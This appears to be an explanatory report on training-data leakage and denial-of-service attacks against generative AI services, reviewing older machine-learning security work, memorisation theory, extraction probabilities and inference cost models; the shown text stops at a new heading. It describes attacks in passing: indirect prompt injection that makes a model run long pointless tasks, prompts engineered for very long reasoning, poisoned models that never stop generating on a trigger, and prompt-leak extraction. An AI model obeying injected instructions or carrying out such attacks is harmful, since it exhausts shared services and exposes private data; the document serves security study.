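# Training-data leakage and denial-of-service attacks on generative AI services, compared with earlier machine-learning security concerns

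## Earlier machine-learning security and how a generative AI service works

A generative AI service lets people send requests to a language model over the internet and returns what the model generates. Developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the trained model writes its answers one token at a time. Running the model to answer a request, called inference, requires expensive processors that many users share.

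This arrangement has two security problems. The first is training-data leakage. A model can memorise passages of its training text and output them later, so a stranger may obtain an email address or several paragraphs of a novel that the developer never meant to release. The second is denial of service. An attacker can stop the service for everybody else by keeping the shared processors busy, either with a flood of traffic or with a few requests that take very long to answer.

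Researchers were attacking machine-learning systems long before today's chatbots existed. They mostly targeted classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a few categories (spam or not spam, intrusion or normal traffic). Much of the vocabulary that people now apply to generative AI dates from that period, and some of it describes generative AI poorly.

### Five older concerns

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, catalogues the known attacks and sorts them by the security goal that the attacker violates. The goals come from ordinary computer security, which usually lists confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) had already applied these three goals to learning systems. Integrity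 means that the system does what its owner intends and not what an attacker wants. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. The NIST report uses "privacy" in place of "confidentiality" because researchers in this field use "privacy" to cover secrets about the model, such as its parameters, as well as secrets in its training data.

| Concern | Example | Asset at risk | Goal violated |
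|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Stickers on a road sign make a vision system misread it | The correctness of a prediction | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Spammers send Gmail millions of messages to mis-train its filter | The trained model | Integrity or availability |
| Model stealing | A customer queries a paid prediction service until the answers suffice to rebuild the model | The provider's parameters | Privacy |
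| Membership inference | An outsider works out that a named person's record was in a study of a rare disease | The fact that someone's data was in the training set | Privacy |
| Model inversion | An attacker reconstructs a typical face for one person whom a face classifier recognises | What the training records look like | Privacy |

Evasion works because a small change to an input can move it across the boundary between two categories. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes move it furthest. One who can only send queries has to search, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Real attackers seem to use much simpler methods. In a case described in the NIST report, Apruzzese and colleagues looked through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial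 examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. An attacker may want to make the model fail generally or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a small patch in an image that makes the model misclassify whatever contains it. The attacker needs some control over the training data or the model's weights, which is hard to get unless the system keeps learning from the public. Microsoft's Tay chatbot learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down in less than a day.

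An attacker needs only a customer's access to steal a model. NIST calls this "model extraction", though "extraction" also means getting memorised text out of a language model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an exact copy is impossible and even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general, so attackers usually get an approximation. But Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of some production language models exactly, up to symmetries, by querying them.

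The last two concerns are the most closely related to training-data leakage. Membership inference works because training lowers a model's error on the records it sees. An attacker can measure the error on a candidate record and guess that it was in the training set if the error falls below some threshold, such as the average error on training records. Versions that need more computation train many imitation models with and without the record and compare them. To extract training data, researchers later had a language model generate a lot of text and used membership inference to pick out the pieces that came from the training set.

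Model inversion tries to recover the content of training data. A classifier outputs labels and confidence scores, so the attacker has to work backwards from those, and the result is an image that resembles the training images of one category rather than any actual record. Because a language model is trained on text and outputs text, it can leak training data word for word.

### When "availability" meant a useless classifier

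*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and flags attacks, as its running example. It classifies attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker influences training, how specific the target is, and which security goal is compromised. The only security goals in this classification are integrity and availability. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the detector. An availability attack causes "so many classification errors" that the system becomes effectively unusable. The detector still runs and answers promptly, but the administrator switches it off because its answers are worthless.

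The Berkeley group briefly mentioned both modern problems in the paper but developed neither idea. They listed failure through denial of service among an attacker's possible goals against a learner, and they remarked that someone who knows a classifier's decision boundary might infer confidential information about the training set.

What they did develop was the attack by errors. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular free filter that scores each word by how much more often it turns up in spam than in legitimate mail. If a fraction *s* of the spam messages and a fraction *h* of the legitimate ones contain a word, the word's raw score is

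*s* / (*s* + *h*),

which runs from 0 (only in legitimate mail) to 1 (only in spam). The attacker sends messages that contain an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in one version. They are plainly junk, so the filter's owner trains on them as spam, and every word in them becomes more suspect. Take a word that occurs in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in 10 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is about 0.09. Add 101 dictionary messages to the spam and it rises to about 0.52. Ordinary mail consists largely of such words, so ordinary mail starts to disappear into the spam folder.

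Nelson and colleagues found that 101 attack messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, were enough that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. They concede that the percentage understates the size of the attack, because dictionary messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. A narrower variant targeted particular emails, such as a rival's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages and correct guesses at only 30% of the words in the target email, it changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

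Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote in *The security of machine learning* that availability attacks "cause denial of service, usually via false positives". A false positive here is a harmless item that the filter blocks, so "denial of service" in a paper of this period may refer to legitimate email that never arrived.

They did include ordinary denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker overwhelms a machine, in their scheme, but noted that such attacks on the learning component were uncommon. They guessed that this was because an attacker who only wants to disable a system has easier ways to do it. They described one possible exception. Some spam filters analyse images, which takes much longer than analysing text, so an attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending many emails with pictures. They did not report anyone having done this, but the idea is an early form of today's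 attacks using prompts that take a lot of computation.

By 2014, the scheme included privacy attacks, but there was still little interest in availability attacks that don't interfere with training. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a study of one common type of classifier, describes such attacks as possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest". That was a fair judgement when most models did roughly the same amount of computation for every input, so an attacker had little to gain from choosing one input over another. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes that gave attackers more to gain. Designers began to build networks that do less computation on easy inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that remove this saving. Models that generate text can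 also produce a very long output from a short input.

### What NIST counts as an attack on machine learning

The 2025 NIST definition of an availability breakdown is wider than the 2006 Berkeley definition. It covers deliberate interference that disrupts other people's ability to get "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, so it includes making a system give correct answers too late, which the Berkeley definition left out. Vassilev and colleagues name three ways to cause a breakdown: poisoned data, poisoned model parameters, and energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that make the model use far more time and electricity than usual. Anyone who can send queries can attempt an energy-latency attack without inside knowledge of the system.

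The catalogue defines a privacy compromise as the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, including details of a model's training data, weights or architecture. It lists training-data extraction as one such attack. Both extraction and the energy-latency attack appear in the half of the catalogue that deals with predictive AI, meaning classifiers and similar models, so training-data leakage and denial of service both had precursors before chatbots. The placement of extraction is a little odd, since its entry refers to generative models.

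For generative AI, the taxonomy extends privacy compromise to cover sensitive information that the model can reach while it runs, such as a company's document collection. It also adds a goal absent from the older scheme, misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions on what a model may output. Its discussion of availability concentrates on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that a model reads on a user's behalf. The instruction makes the model carry out a long, pointless task before it answers. The taxonomy presents this attack as a proof of concept.

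Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides on the same catalogue, Vassilev (2025) likewise refers flaws in the hosting platform to other standards. A flood of traffic that takes a chatbot offline is therefore not an attack on machine learning in NIST's sense, since it would work just as well against an online shop. A handful of prompts that each tie up a processor for minutes would count as one.

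The boundary is more useful for a catalogue than for someone who has to keep a service running. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) had already argued that a model can be only as secure as the system that hosts it, and that availability makes sense only for the system as a whole.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes a forty-page contract into a chat window and asks for a summary.

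The request first reaches the network edge, the outermost machines of the provider or of a company it pays to absorb hostile traffic. These machines handle connections and packets and do not run a language model, so rejecting a request here takes very little computation. Next, the service checks the user's login and applies a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens one account may send in a given time.

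A router then assigns the request to one of many instances, each a copy of the model on its own graphics processors (GPUs), and the request waits in a queue. The router chooses an instance based on measurements such as each instance's queue length and memory use. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), these measurements are periodic snapshots and may be out of date when the router uses them, particularly when the load is shifting.

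Inference itself has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the contract in parallel and produces the first token of the answer, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes. The model also fills the KV cache during prefill. Each layer that relates tokens to earlier ones stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, so that later steps need not recompute them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) surveys ways of managing this cache. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic at once, so the processor's computing power limits its speed.

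Decode then produces the rest of the summary, one token per step. Each step involves little arithmetic, but the processor has to read the request's entire KV cache from memory, so memory speed limits how fast decode runs. That read takes longer as the request grows, according to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026). The forty pages therefore slow every step of the summary, and each token added to the answer slows the steps after it. Decode ends when the model generates a special end-of-sequence token or the answer reaches a cap. Many recent models first generate reasoning tokens, in which they work towards the answer. The user often never sees these, but each one still takes a decode step.

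Meanwhile, the instance is also serving other users. Modern systems use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave a running batch without waiting for one another to finish. Memory limits the size of the batch, because each request's share of the KV cache grows with every token. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) notes that the length of an answer is not known in advance, so the scheduler cannot set aside the right amount of memory. When the cache fills up, the system interrupts some of the running requests and frees their memory. Those requests must later recompute or reload what they lost, which adds work to an instance that is already overloaded.

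Prefill and decode also compete. A scheduler that favours prefill causes pauses in answers already being generated, while one that favours decode makes new requests wait. Engineers reduce this conflict by splitting long prefills into chunks or by running the two stages on separate machines. These measures also help with legitimate heavy use, such as a request containing a forty-page contract, which strains the system in the same way as an attack but to a lesser degree.

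Finally, the answer may pass through an output filter before it reaches the user. Vassilev and colleagues describe filters that are themselves language models and judge whether the prompt, the answer or both are acceptable. They caution that attackers can fool these filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. The output filter is the natural place for a run-time check against training-data leakage, because the memorised passage is not in the user's request and the model generates it only during decode.

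### Floods and expensive requests

Denial-of-service attacks can target two parts of a generative AI service. A volumetric attack sends more traffic or requests than the service can handle, and it first overloads network capacity, connection tables and the front-end servers. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send this traffic at once. A resource-consumption attack sends requests that each take unusually large amounts of computation or memory to answer. It exhausts resources deeper in the service, namely processor time, memory bandwidth and space in the KV cache.

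The load on a service is the number of requests multiplied by the average computation per request, and each of the two attacks increases a different factor. Gu and colleagues explain that rate limits and payload filters count requests and measure their size, so a well-formed prompt of ordinary length passes both. The amount of computation it requires becomes apparent only once inference has begun. They compare this to an older attack on ordinary software, in which an attacker sends a web server a short piece of text that makes its pattern-matching code run for an extremely long time. The defences they survey are therefore in the model and the serving system, where an operator can cap the computation a single request may use.

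The categories overlap in practice, since an attacker with many accounts can send many resource-intensive requests. High resource use per request does not necessarily cause an outage. Gu and colleagues point out that the same increase may be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another, depending on how much spare capacity the operator keeps, whether a cap or timeout cuts the request off, and whether other users share the overloaded part.

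### Which data leaks

"Data leak" has several meanings in this field, and the remedies have little in common. In training-data leakage, the model outputs text from its training set. Because the model's parameters encode this text, the model can output it to a user who supplied none of it, even if the provider has deleted every database the service uses.

A prompt leak exposes information from the model's input rather than its training data. A chat request usually includes material that the user does not see, such as the application developer's standing instructions or passages from a company's files. A user can sometimes get the model to repeat this material. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The developer can keep a secret from leaking this way by leaving it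 out of the input.

Other leaks can occur without involving the model. A fault in account handling may show one customer's conversation to another, or an intruder may copy a database of chat logs. These are ordinary software security failures. They are relevant to training-data leakage only if the provider later trains a new model on its users' conversations, because the new model's answers can then reveal those conversations.

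Under a heading about sensitive training data, Vassilev and colleagues say that generative models can sometimes simply repeat private information from the current conversation. They then report that certain models reveal email addresses and similar details at rates above 8%. The passage does not make clear whether that figure counts leaks from the training data or from the conversation.

Machine-learning engineers also use "data leakage", usually to mean that test data has got into the training set, so that a model's test score overstates how well it will do on new material. This normally involves no attacker and no secret. Both kinds of leakage can occur in the same model, however. If a model has memorised the questions and answers of a public benchmark, it will score too well on that benchmark, and a user may also be able to extract the text.

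## Theory of memorised text and of the cost of a request

Several theoretical papers argue that a learner may have to memorise rare examples to do well on new data. If so, better training may not be able to remove memorisation without making the model perform worse on new data. Memorisation still looks like a fault in training when the memorised text is something like a stranger's phone number, which does not help a model learn how language works.

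### Why rare examples can force memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies classifiers that learn from long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of example are common and many kinds are rare. A training set of bird photographs, for instance, might contain thousands of pigeons on pavements and a single heron in flight at dusk. Feldman calls each kind a subpopulation.

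Suppose only one of the *n* examples in a training set comes from a certain subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up around 1/*n* of all data, the model will probably encounter it again, so memorising the example's label is useful. If the subpopulation is much rarer, the model will almost never encounter it again, and memorising the label gains nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases. Long-tailed data contains enough useful singletons that ignoring them all would noticeably reduce accuracy, so the most accurate learner memorises every singleton, including the useless ones.

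Feldman defines memorisation by comparing a model trained on the full training set with one trained on the same set without a particular example. The first model has memorised that example's label if it is much more likely than the second to predict it correctly, for instance by 50 percentage points.

Feldman's main theorem gives the cost of not memorising. In the simplest version, where all the labels are correct,

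expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the share of all data that a subpopulation can be expected to make up, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. If α is that share,

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E means the average over the possible values of α. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that one of the *n* examples comes from the subpopulation and the others do not.

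Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose sizes follow Zipf's law, so the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Each singleton that the model gets wrong adds at least about 0.47/*n* to its error, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%.

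The argument depends on several assumptions. The learner must not know beforehand which subpopulations are common, and it must be unable to infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data. Predicting the training example correctly must also make the model more likely to be right about other members of the same subpopulation, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Finally, a good share of the data must lie in subpopulations with a frequency near 1/*n*, because otherwise ignoring singletons adds almost no error.

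Some experiments support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that accuracy dropped significantly when they left memorised examples from standard image datasets out of training. In an earlier experiment, some training techniques made a network worse at fitting random labels with little effect on its real accuracy, which seemed to count against the theory. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks still fitted the true labels nearly perfectly, so they had hardly stopped memorising. But according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising may do harm when many labels are wrong, and it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

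### From labels to whole examples

Labels are rarely secret, and a model that has memorised the label "heron" for one photograph has not revealed the photograph. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from labels to the content of the examples.

Brown and colleagues study a problem in which each example is a string of *d* bits from one of many clusters. Every cluster fixes the bits at a few positions and leaves the rest random, and the learner must identify which cluster a new string comes from. If the training data contains only one string from a cluster, the learner cannot distinguish the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to store a large part of the string, including random bits. They prove that, with *n* training strings, any learner close to the best possible accuracy stores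 a constant fraction of all *nd* bits, even when most of that information is irrelevant to the task. They also prove that an accurate model for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, a simplified version of what a language model does, has to encode some training examples almost completely.

These results concern the information a model contains, but an attacker must also be able to extract it. Brown and colleagues note that their bounds do not show whether anyone could recover the data with a reasonable amount of computation, although they did recover singletons from simple classifiers that they had trained on artificial data. They also assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they concede is a significant simplification for natural language.

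The need to memorise shrinks as examples accumulate. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied how much a model must retain about its training examples beyond what it needs to know about their source. If a cluster's points follow a bell curve around a centre in *d* dimensions, an accurate learner with *n* examples of the cluster needs on the order of *d*/*n* bits of this excess information. For the bit strings of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, as *d*/2²ⁿ. With ten examples, the two requirements are roughly *d*/10 and *d*/1,000,000 bits. The examples must be different, because ten copies of one web page are no more help than one in separating the details that matter from the accidental ones.

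Feldman and colleagues connect this to language models by noting that a language model is a classifier with the next token as the label, and that contexts with similar meanings form clusters, many of them rare. The analogy is plausible but proves nothing about any actual language model. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

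For some kinds of data, every accurate learner has to memorise, so a developer cannot count on removing memorisation without losing accuracy. Methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, should reduce accuracy most on rare cases. A model may still have memorised email addresses that it did not need.

### How likely a model is to output a passage

A model may encode a passage and still hardly ever output it. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, one can calculate how likely it is to generate a given passage after a given prompt. If the passage consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₖ, its generation probability is the product

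*q* = P(*y*₁ | prompt) × P(*y*₂ | prompt, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₖ | prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁).

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use this product to distinguish two terms that people often confuse. A model has memorised a training passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability compared with similar text from outside the training set. The passage is extractable if a user can get the model to output it.

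The probabilities also depend on how the service picks tokens. Under greedy decoding, the service always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Many commercial services instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, often from only the *k* most probable (top-*k* sampling).

In the usual test for extraction, a researcher takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 exactly. If it does, the passage is "discoverably extractable". *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines this for a prefix and suffix of any length. Some researchers have used prefixes of up to 500 tokens, and others 32 tokens for each part. The suffix needs to be fairly long, because a capable model can often guess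 a short one.

A yes-or-no test of this kind can mislead. Hayes and colleagues give an example from the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. For the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the model's most probable token matched the original, but the original's 37th token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding picked the most probable token instead, so the rest of the answer drifted away from the original and the passage failed the test. With top-*k* sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so a user would need about six tries on average.

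Hayes and colleagues therefore count tries. If one try produces the suffix with probability *q*, then *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the suffix appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

They call a passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if this is at least *p*. The number of tries needed is

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

If a single try succeeds with probability *q* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. It reaches 90% after 230 tries, since log 0.1 / log 0.99 is about 229.1.

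For a suffix of 50 tokens, *q* = 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91 for each token. Small changes in that figure make an enormous difference to the attacker:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 29 |
| 0.912 | 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 446 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 161,000 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

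Researchers with access to the model's probabilities don't need to generate text repeatedly. They can feed the model the full passage once and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each token. Hayes and colleagues checked this method by generating 1,000 sequences for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

An outsider who sees only text has to make the attempts, and a rate limit restricts how many one account can make. The outsider also has to recognise the right answer among 230. Hayes and colleagues note that this is easy for a phone or card number because there are other ways to check whether the number is real. A sentence from a private letter would be much harder to confirm.

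At very low probabilities, the formula no longer describes a practical threat. Cooper and colleagues consider *q* = 10⁻²¹, at which a 95% chance of seeing the passage requires about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. A probability that small can still be evidence of memorisation if comparable text outside the training set has an even lower probability. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if there is evidence that the model memorised it and a fixed procedure is nearly certain to generate it within a realistic number of queries.

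Hayes and colleagues define a variant of the formula that allows small differences from the original, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that don't have to generate tokens from left to right.

A membership-inference attacker already holds the complete record and learns at most one bit about it, namely whether it was in the training data. That bit can do harm, as when it reveals that a patient took part in a study of a rare disease, but it gives the attacker no new content. An extraction attacker starts with a prefix, or with nothing, and can obtain text they have never seen.

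A valid extraction shows that a passage was in the training set, since a model cannot memorise text it was not trained on, but a failed extraction does not show that the passage was absent. As in membership inference, the researcher who runs the 50-token test holds the whole passage, but uses the second half only to check the model's answer.

### What one request costs

For leakage it matters which tokens a model generates, and for denial of service it matters how many. The cost of a request to the provider is

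*C* = *C*(prefill) + *C*(decode).

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, a paper on prompts that cause very long reasoning, give the main terms for a standard model. Let *I* be the number of input tokens, *G* the number of generated tokens (reasoning tokens plus the answer) and *d* the width of the model, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent one token. Leaving out constants,

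*C*(prefill) ~ *Id*² + *I*²*d*

*C*(decode) ~ *Gd*² + *GId* + *G*²*d*.

The terms with *d*² come from passing each token through the feed-forward parts of the model. The others come from attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Since *d* is usually in the thousands, the *d*² terms dominate in short requests, and computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. In very long requests, the terms with squared lengths dominate, and doubling the length more than doubles the computation.

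Liu and colleagues simplify this to *C* ≈ κ(*I* + *G*), where κ is the cost per token. This simplification probably understates the cost of generated tokens, because each takes a separate decode step.

An attacker chooses *I* directly and can influence *G*, because the prompt affects how soon the model generates the end-of-sequence token. One short sentence can pose a problem that takes thousands of reasoning tokens. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by someone who has no access to the model's parameters or probabilities. The attacker sends a prompt, measures the length of the answer, adjusts the prompt and tries again.

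By the simple formula, an ordinary request with 100 input tokens and 400 generated tokens costs 500κ. An attack request with the same number of input tokens that generates 31,900 tokens costs 32,000κ, an amplification factor of 64.

Gu and colleagues define an attack's amplification factor as the cost of the attack request divided by the median cost of comparable ordinary requests. They point out that when an attack reaches the provider's output limit, the factor is roughly that limit divided by the length of an ordinary answer, so it reflects the provider's settings as much as the attacker's skill. Dividing the length of the output by the length of the attacker's prompt gives a larger number but is a poor guide to the extra load.

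If a fraction *m* of all requests are malicious and each costs *A* times as much as an ordinary one, they take up

*mA* / (*mA* + 1 − *m*)

of the total computation. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with 10% malicious traffic and a response cap of about 32,000 tokens, the attackers used 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. If the 10% refers to requests, the formula gives an average malicious request about 16 times the cost of an ordinary one.

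The provider bears nearly all of the extra cost of long answers when customers pay a flat subscription, but under per-token pricing the attacker pays for them too.

### How seven requests can fill the memory

Memory can run out before computing power does. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, where each layer has 8 key-value heads, parallel units that each store their own key and value for every token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token in the KV cache then needs

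2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. The first 2 counts the key and the value. A request of 32,000 tokens needs about 10.5 GB.

This model's parameters take up another 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so the provider has to spread the model over several processors. If 80 GB remain free for the cache, it can hold 488 requests of 500 tokens or 7 requests of 32,000 tokens.

Long requests also hold their memory for longer. The ordinary request above ends after 400 decode steps and the attack request after 31,900. The number of tokens in the cache, summed over all steps, is about 120,000 for the ordinary request and about 512 million for the attack request. By this measure, the attack request uses more than 4,000 times as much of the cache, although it has only 64 times as many tokens.

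The scheduler cannot predict which requests will grow this long, so it may admit dozens of them and then have to interrupt some. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that fills the shared cache, so that new requests wait and the system keeps interrupting running ones. In their tests, this did more damage than long outputs alone.

### Hash collisions and slow regular expressions

Gu and colleagues compare computationally demanding prompts to slow pattern-matching, which is one kind of algorithmic-complexity attack. In such attacks, an attacker feeds a program the inputs its method handles worst. Another kind exploits hash tables.

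A hash table lets a program find a stored item almost immediately by calculating a number from the item's name and using it to choose a slot. If an attacker sends names that all end up in the same slot, the program has to compare each new name with all the earlier ones, so 10,000 names take about 50 million comparisons instead of the usual 10,000 or so. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text. Some programs try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if it fails, go back and try another. With certain patterns, each extra character doubles the number of ways to try, so a text of 30 characters can take a billion attempts.

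The computation needed to generate text grows much more slowly than that. It rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens until the context becomes very long, so an attacker gains by making the model take more steps. The cap on output also sets a firm maximum.

The older attacks are easier to fix, however. Programmers can mix a secret random number into the hash calculation so that an attacker cannot predict which names will collide. They can also switch to a pattern-matching method whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Legitimate users still get the same results. A language model has no similar wasted work to remove, because a paying customer may want a long chain of reasoning. A work budget, which caps the computation a request may use, can therefore cut off honest users as well as attackers.

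### When a slowdown becomes an outage

Whether a more expensive request does any harm depends first on slack, the spare time or capacity a system has. Gu and colleagues consider a request that goes through several stages in turn and normally takes time *T*. An attack makes one stage *A* times slower, and that stage normally accounts for a fraction *f* of the total. The whole request then takes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long as before. If the application gives up after time *D*, the request fails only if

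*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

Suppose an answer normally takes 2 seconds and the application gives up after 10. If the stage that the attack slows down normally accounts for 90% of the time, an amplification factor of about 5.4 for that stage is enough to cause a timeout. If it accounts for only 5%, the factor has to exceed 81. The unaffected stages can greatly dilute the slowdown. In one attack on the camera software of a self-driving car, the object-tracking stage became 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera pipeline became only 28 times slower. A chatbot is less protected by this dilution because decode takes up most of the time in a long answer.

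Caps limit *A*. If the longest permitted answer still finishes before the deadline, no single prompt can cause a timeout on an otherwise idle system. Many operators set generous caps. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens of output, far more than a typical translation needs. A cap also changes the damage, because the system now cuts answers short or drops requests. When researchers attacked a chain of models protected by such limits, the system either slowed almost to a standstill or discarded 96.7% of its data.

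On a busy service, requests also wait for one another, and waiting times rise steeply near full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one server, the average response time is the processing time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. If an attacker's prompts raise the average work per request by 20%, a service at 50% of capacity goes to 60%, and its average response time increases by half. A service at 80% goes to 96%, and its average response time becomes six times as long. Beyond 100%, the queue keeps growing until requests time out or the service turns them away. An inference server works on requests in batches, so these figures do not apply to it exactly, but it too can receive work faster than it completes it.

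Gu and colleagues report a similar effect in an image-recognition system that processes easy pictures on the user's device and sends difficult ones to a shared model in the cloud. Slightly altered pictures raised demand on the cloud model by a factor of 2.16 without any additional requests. When the service was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

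Because customers share processors, someone who sends expensive prompts delays the answers of others who send ordinary requests. Other shared components can spread delays in the same way. For example, several applications may rely on one guardrail, a model that screens their inputs, and a single malicious document that makes the guardrail reason at length can hold up all of them. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how long ordinary users wait and how much of their work is completed during an attack. The attacker's own wait can be long even when other users notice no delay.

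### What remains when the attacker stops

In evasion, an attacker looks for an input *x*′ close to *x* for which the model gives a different and wrong output, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*). The weakness lies in the model's weights and persists between attacks, but the attacker has to present an altered input each time they want a wrong answer, and they obtain no training data.

Extraction is possible when some prompt makes the model generate a passage from the training data with a probability *q* high enough for the passage to appear within the available number of tries. This condition depends on the weights and not on traffic, so it holds even while the service is idle, and for every copy of the weights. A rate limit reduces the number of tries and an output filter may catch the passage, but the memorised text stays in the model until someone changes the weights. The developer also cannot take back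 text that the model has already released.

Exhaustion occurs when the requests arriving over some period require more computation or memory than the service has. According to Gu and colleagues, the effect of a resource-intensive input ends when the attacker withdraws it.

Recovery can still take time. Suppose that requests arrive at 150% of capacity for ten minutes and the service keeps them all in its queue. Five minutes' worth of work then remains. If ordinary traffic uses 80% of capacity, only 20% is free for the backlog, and clearing it takes another 25 minutes.

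Client software often resends failed requests, which adds to the load. With up to three retries and a failure rate of 50%, each request leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts, matching the prediction in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026). That would take a service from 50% of its capacity to about 94%. The prediction assumes unlimited queues, and the paper's simulations with limited queues gave different figures.

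In some systems, an overload can outlast its cause. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) analyses a web server that queries a database when an answer is not in its cache. The server abandons queries that take too long and caches only the answers that arrive in time. Once the database has fallen behind, it keeps processing queries that the server has already abandoned. New answers then arrive too late as well, so the cache stays empty and the load on the database does not fall. An inference service could enter a similar state if it kept generating answers for users who had already given up. Its operator could break the cycle by emptying the queue and temporarily blocking retries.

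An attacker who can tamper with a model can make it keep using extra computation. Gu and colleagues describe poisoned models that never generate the end-of-sequence token when the prompt contains a trigger. Like memorised text, this fault is stored in the weights, so no change in traffic removes it. A cap on output length still ends each of those answers, but it does not stop the model from revealing a memorised phone number, which is only a few tokens long.

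## Laboratory experiments on training-data leakage

A researcher who has a model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to generate a given passage, and one who also has the training data can check whether the passage appears in it. Customers of a commercial service can usually do neither. Most of what researchers know about memorisation therefore comes from models they could run themselves or models whose developers searched the training data for them.

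### Passages from GPT-2

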